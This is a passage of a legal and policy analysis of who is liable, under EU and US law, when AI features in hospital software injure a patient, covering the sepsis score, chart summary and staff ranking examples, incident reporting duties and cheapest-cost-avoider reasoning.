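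The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to pay for injuries that its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The Directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

A free product is treated like a paid one if the manufacturer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The hospital's vendor does, since the free update is part of software the hospital pays for. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds such software into its own product, the vendor is liable for it, not the volunteers who wrote it.

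The Directive covers products supplied after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by a day. The hospital already has its three features, so the 1985 rules apply to them in their current form, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. But a product counts as newly supplied when someone substantially modifies it, including by an update. Unless product-safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it increases the danger and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Retraining the sepsis score in 2027 could meet that test. The rest of the patient's claim assumes that the vendor supplied or substantially modified the score after 8 December 2026.

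Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished when Reed Smith's law-firm survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), appeared less than four months before the deadline. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

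A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a private vendor directly under the Directive, because directives bind only states. The patient would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or sue the state for its delay.

### Who may claim, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although their heirs and insurers can take over a claim. The hospital therefore cannot use the Directive to recover its own costs, such as the cost of checking other patients' records for missed sepsis.

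If the hospital compensates the patient, it may be able to take over his claim, where national law or the settlement allows. The liability cap in the hospital's contract with the vendor might then not apply, because Article 15 forbids contractual limits on liability "in relation to the injured person". Courts would have to decide whether that protection passes to the hospital with the claim.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. The patient could claim his medical costs and lost earnings. He could claim for pain and suffering only if national law allows it.

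Discrimination, breaches of privacy, and financial loss without injury or damage do not by themselves give anyone a product claim. A nurse who lost a promotion because of the staff ranking (C) would therefore have to rely on employment law. If the ranking caused her to develop diagnosed depression, she could try a product claim, but she would have to show that the software was unsafe, not just unfair.

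### Proving that a silent score was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union give a smoke alarm as an example. The comparison only partly helps the patient, because a smoke alarm that does not sound in a fire has plainly failed, whereas a sepsis score estimates a probability. Even the newer Epic model missed between about a fifth and two-fifths of cases in outside tests.

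The patient would do better to identify a specific fault, which is that the feature displayed a low risk score based on a twelve-hour-old temperature when it could have shown that it lacked recent data. A warning in the manual about fresh readings would not be enough to protect the vendor from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the later release of a better version would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

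Once the patient has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of the score. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Selling the score without medical-device certification could qualify.
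- An obvious malfunction caused the injury. A silent score probably would not qualify, since it looks the same as a correct score for a healthy patient.

If technical complexity would still make the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions.

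The hardest dispute may be over causation. The vendor can argue that a score that failed to flag the patient left him no worse off than he would have been before the update, without a score. The patient can reply that a sound score would have alerted the nurse in time to treat him. He can also argue that the update did leave him worse off, citing paper charts that would show regular checks until the update and none afterwards. This second argument would fail if the nurses had never relied on the alerts.

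The logs could be deleted before anyone looks for them, because the AI Act requires them to be kept for a minimum of only six months, and that requirement does not apply yet. The patient has three years to sue, counting from when he knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The hospital should therefore save the logs as soon as it suspects that software contributed to an injury.

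### Defences that fail against the patient

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A vendor that can install updates has that control.

The vendor will also point out that the hospital took temperatures too rarely and could have switched the score off. Under Article 13, mistakes by a third party such as the hospital do not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. The patient's own negligence can reduce that amount, but he was asleep in a hospital bed. The vendor can try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

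Somebody has to bear the cost of working out each party's share, and the vendor and the hospital are better able to do so than the patient. That is the reason for making the vendor pay in full for an injury that the hospital's habits helped to cause, though it may seem harsh.

In many member states the vendor could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument would be difficult here, since a short test on the ward would have revealed the problem. Finland plans to keep its existing rule, which gives manufacturers no such defence.

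Denmark's draft product liability rules would make resellers liable unless they could prove they were not at fault, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

### Suing the hospital in Europe

A hospital doesn't become a product's manufacturer by using it. In a 2011 case about a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in Besançon, the EU's Court of Justice held that the old product rules did not govern a hospital that only used the mattress to treat him. The court let France keep its rule that public hospitals are liable for defective equipment even when they are not at fault. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, patient insurance covers many avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence.

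The hospital could be treated as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the score without the vendor's consent, for example by retraining it, and then put it into service. Otherwise, in most countries the patient would have to show that the hospital was careless. He could argue that a reasonable hospital would have kept the paper charts until it had tested the score.

He would have to do this without the Directive's presumptions, which apply only to product claims. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In October, lawmakers were still split over reviving the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).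 For now, the patient may find it easier to win against the vendor than against the hospital, the party he knows.

### If the chart summary had caused the injury

Suppose instead that the chart summary (A) left out an allergy and a doctor prescribed the wrong drug. The vendor could argue that the summary is only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had printed harmful advice to apply grated horseradish to the skin, because the advice was a service and did not make the newspaper a defective product. That precedent fits the summary poorly, because the patient's complaint would be about the software that left out the allergy, and software is a product under the Directive.

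He could also sue the language model's developer, as the maker of a defective component. If both companies are liable, he can claim the full amount from either. The developer could defend itself by proving that the defect was due to the vendor's design or instructions, for example because the vendor sent the model only the most recent notes.

The vendor cannot avoid liability in a similar way if the developer replaces the model and the new one omits more allergies. The vendor remains responsible for the developer's updates because it built the model into its product and accepts those updates. It might recover the compensation it pays from the developer, unless it has waived that right by contract, which the Directive allows when the developer is a small company.

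### Whether software is a product in American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Directive. State courts developed most product liability law around physical goods, and they disagree about whether it applies to software. Where courts do not apply it, a patient usually has to prove that the vendor was careless.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known recent case on this question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

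The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the ruling. It does not bind other courts, but its distinction would help the hospital's patient, because he objects to how the score handled missing data, which is a question of design. The chart summary would be a harder case, because a vendor could describe an omission as part of what the software expressed.

Medical-device law can block a claim before a court reaches this question. The Supreme Court has held that full premarket approval bars many claims under state law, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. A vendor that used 510(k) clearance, the cheaper route to market, may therefore be easier to sue. Vendors of medical products can also argue that they owed warnings to the doctor, not the patient. That defence is weak if the vendor announced the feature only as an "improvement", because the doctor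 received no useful warning either.

### Negligence by the hospital and its staff

American courts usually treat a hospital as a provider of care, not a seller of products, so the patient would have to prove the hospital was negligent. He could accuse the nurse of failing to notice his symptoms, and the hospital of letting its staff rely on an untested score. A low score does not excuse a nurse who ignores an obviously ill patient. If the patient looked well and the nurse followed the ward's practice, the hospital is the more plausible defendant.

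A court can reject the hospital's defence that many hospitals don't test every model they use. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its boats lacked working radios that would have warned them of the weather. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The hospital could also say that it did not know the score existed. This might help in the first few days after the update, but after nurses had responded to alerts for months, its ignorance would be evidence of poor supervision. Because the hospital is public, state law may also limit the damages or require the patient to give notice of a claim within months, possibly before he has learned about the score.

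### The staff ranking and the vendor as agent

A nurse who believes the staff ranking discriminates against her can sue the hospital, because employers are bound by discrimination law even when they use software. The court in *Mobley v. Workday* may decide whether she can also sue the vendor.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claims its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they gave Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She did not decide whether the software had actually discriminated.

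In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants with age claims against Workday to proceed as a group. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and that on 10 November Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse a wider class action. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

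Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. It argues that each customer switches the features on and configures them, and that recruiters choose whom to reject. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, that casts doubt on whether the AI caused the rejections, though no one can tell from a rejection letter alone how an employer reached its decision.

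The vendor could not say that the hospital switched the ranking on. But the nurse would have a new difficulty in showing that the vendor was the hospital's agent, because an agent normally acts with the consent of whoever it represents, and the hospital never asked the vendor to rank anyone. She could argue that the hospital accepted the vendor's role once its managers knew about the ranking and kept using it. The agency theory might still fail for the first few days, before anyone in authority knew, because the vendor had acted alone.

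### Liability bills in Congress

No federal bill has settled these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developers of AI systems for defective design or inadequate warnings. An organisation that used a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed or intentionally misused it. The vendor would therefore be the main defendant in a lawsuit over the sepsis score.

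The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers published certain information about it. Its supporters can fairly say that professionals are trained to judge advice and that the protection would reward openness. But this reasoning depends on the professional having chosen the tool and read the information, and no nurse or doctor at the hospital did either.

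The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes it as making frontier AI developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would fit an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer. The act might not cover a language model that omits an allergy, and it probably would not cover a small vendor's sepsis model. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current session ends in January 2027.

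### Why the injury may not be reported as an AI incident

Compensating a patient doesn't warn other hospitals that use the same score, but a report could. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the incident is linked to its system, or is reasonably likely to be, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone died. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

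Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 but, like the right to an explanation, has no effect until the high-risk rules start. Those rules start in December 2027 for the staff ranking and in August 2028 for the sepsis score. The deployer's duty starts on the same dates, and the relief for systems already on the market could delay both.

Even then, the vendor would not report the patient's kidney damage under the AI Act. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and vendors report injuries under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. This avoids duplicate reports, but the injury would be recorded as a device incident, and anyone counting AI incidents could miss it.

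An injury caused by the chart summary might not reach any official record. If the summary is neither high-risk nor a medical device, the vendor has no duty under either law to report the injury. The developer of the language model must report serious incidents to the AI Office if its model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. But the developer would first have to hear about the missing allergy from the vendor, which has no duty to pass that information on.

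The EU treats security problems in ordinary software more strictly. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A full notification must follow within 72 hours. The vendor would have to report an attacker who used a flaw in the record software to delete allergies from charts, but the rule would not apply if the vendor's own language model left allergies out of summaries.

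All these duties, like American hospitals' reports to the FDA, depend on someone noticing that software was involved, but a nurse would probably record the patient's injury as "delayed treatment". A simple remedy is to add a question to the hospital's own incident form about which automated scores or summaries staff saw, or expected to see, before the event. Someone who knows the inventory of AI features should then check the answers against the logs.

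### Responsibility spread across many suppliers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm caused by computer systems. Many people build a system, so no one feels responsible for the whole. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer for human choices. Companies claim ownership of software but refuse liability for it. She proposed higher standards of care and strict liability, under which producers are liable without proof of carelessness. The new Directive adopts much the same remedy.

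*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, updates Nissenbaum's argument, which she made when companies mostly shipped finished software. It describes AI as a set of linked services, in which one company's model runs inside another's product and each can change while customers are using it. The paper uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is in the chain. A rule that assigns companies duties by fixed role can fail if a company lacks the information or control to perform them.

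Their account fits the chart summary closely but the sepsis score less well, because one company built the sepsis model, chose the alert level and switched it on. Blaming the whole supply chain for the sepsis score's failure would make responsibility look more spread out than it is.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Economists ask who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take the precaution, and society spends the least on preventing accidents. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

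In this invented calculation, 100 hospitals use the sepsis score, and each has some wards that take temperatures only twice a day. Each hospital has a 5% chance a year of a serious injury costing €1 million, so the expected harm is €50,000 a year per hospital, or €5 million a year across all 100. The vendor could make the score show "not enough data" for a one-time cost of €200,000. Or each hospital could find the problem with a €15,000 local test and correct its own practice, at a total cost of €1.5 million.

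The vendor can prevent the injuries most cheaply, at €2,000 per hospital. But a hospital that doesn't test could still be negligent. Under a formula that Judge Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is careless if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*, and here €15,000 < 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €50,000

But if only one hospital takes temperatures so rarely, the vendor would have to spend €200,000 to prevent €50,000 of expected harm a year, while the hospital could prevent it for €15,000. The vendor should therefore bear most of the liability for faults that recur across customers, and the hospital should bear most of it for faults that arise from its own unusual practice.

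An off switch doesn't always make the customer the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. Turning a feature off takes one click, but someone first has to learn that the feature exists and find out whether it does more harm than good. A hundred hospitals would each have to repeat that work, while the vendor could send them all one clear notice with its test results. Until it does, the vendor should bear most of the cost of any harm. Once a hospital has the notice, the test results and a working switch, it can make an informed choice, and it should bear more of the cost if it leaves the feature on without a local check.

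The Directive can produce roughly this result, because the vendor pays the patient first and can then try to recover a share from the hospital. But if the patient instead sues the hospital for negligence and wins, the liability cap in the contract may stop the hospital from recovering the vendor's share, and the vendor would lose much of its reason to fix the score.

Vendors can object that liability makes them pay for the injuries a feature causes but gives them no credit for those it prevents. If the same score prevented 20 serious injuries a year and caused five, a vendor that earned nothing from it might withdraw it, and patients would be worse off. This is a good reason to let vendors charge for such a score, so that the price can cover insurance and testing. But it does little to justify switching the score on untested, since most of the benefit would remain after a few months of testing.
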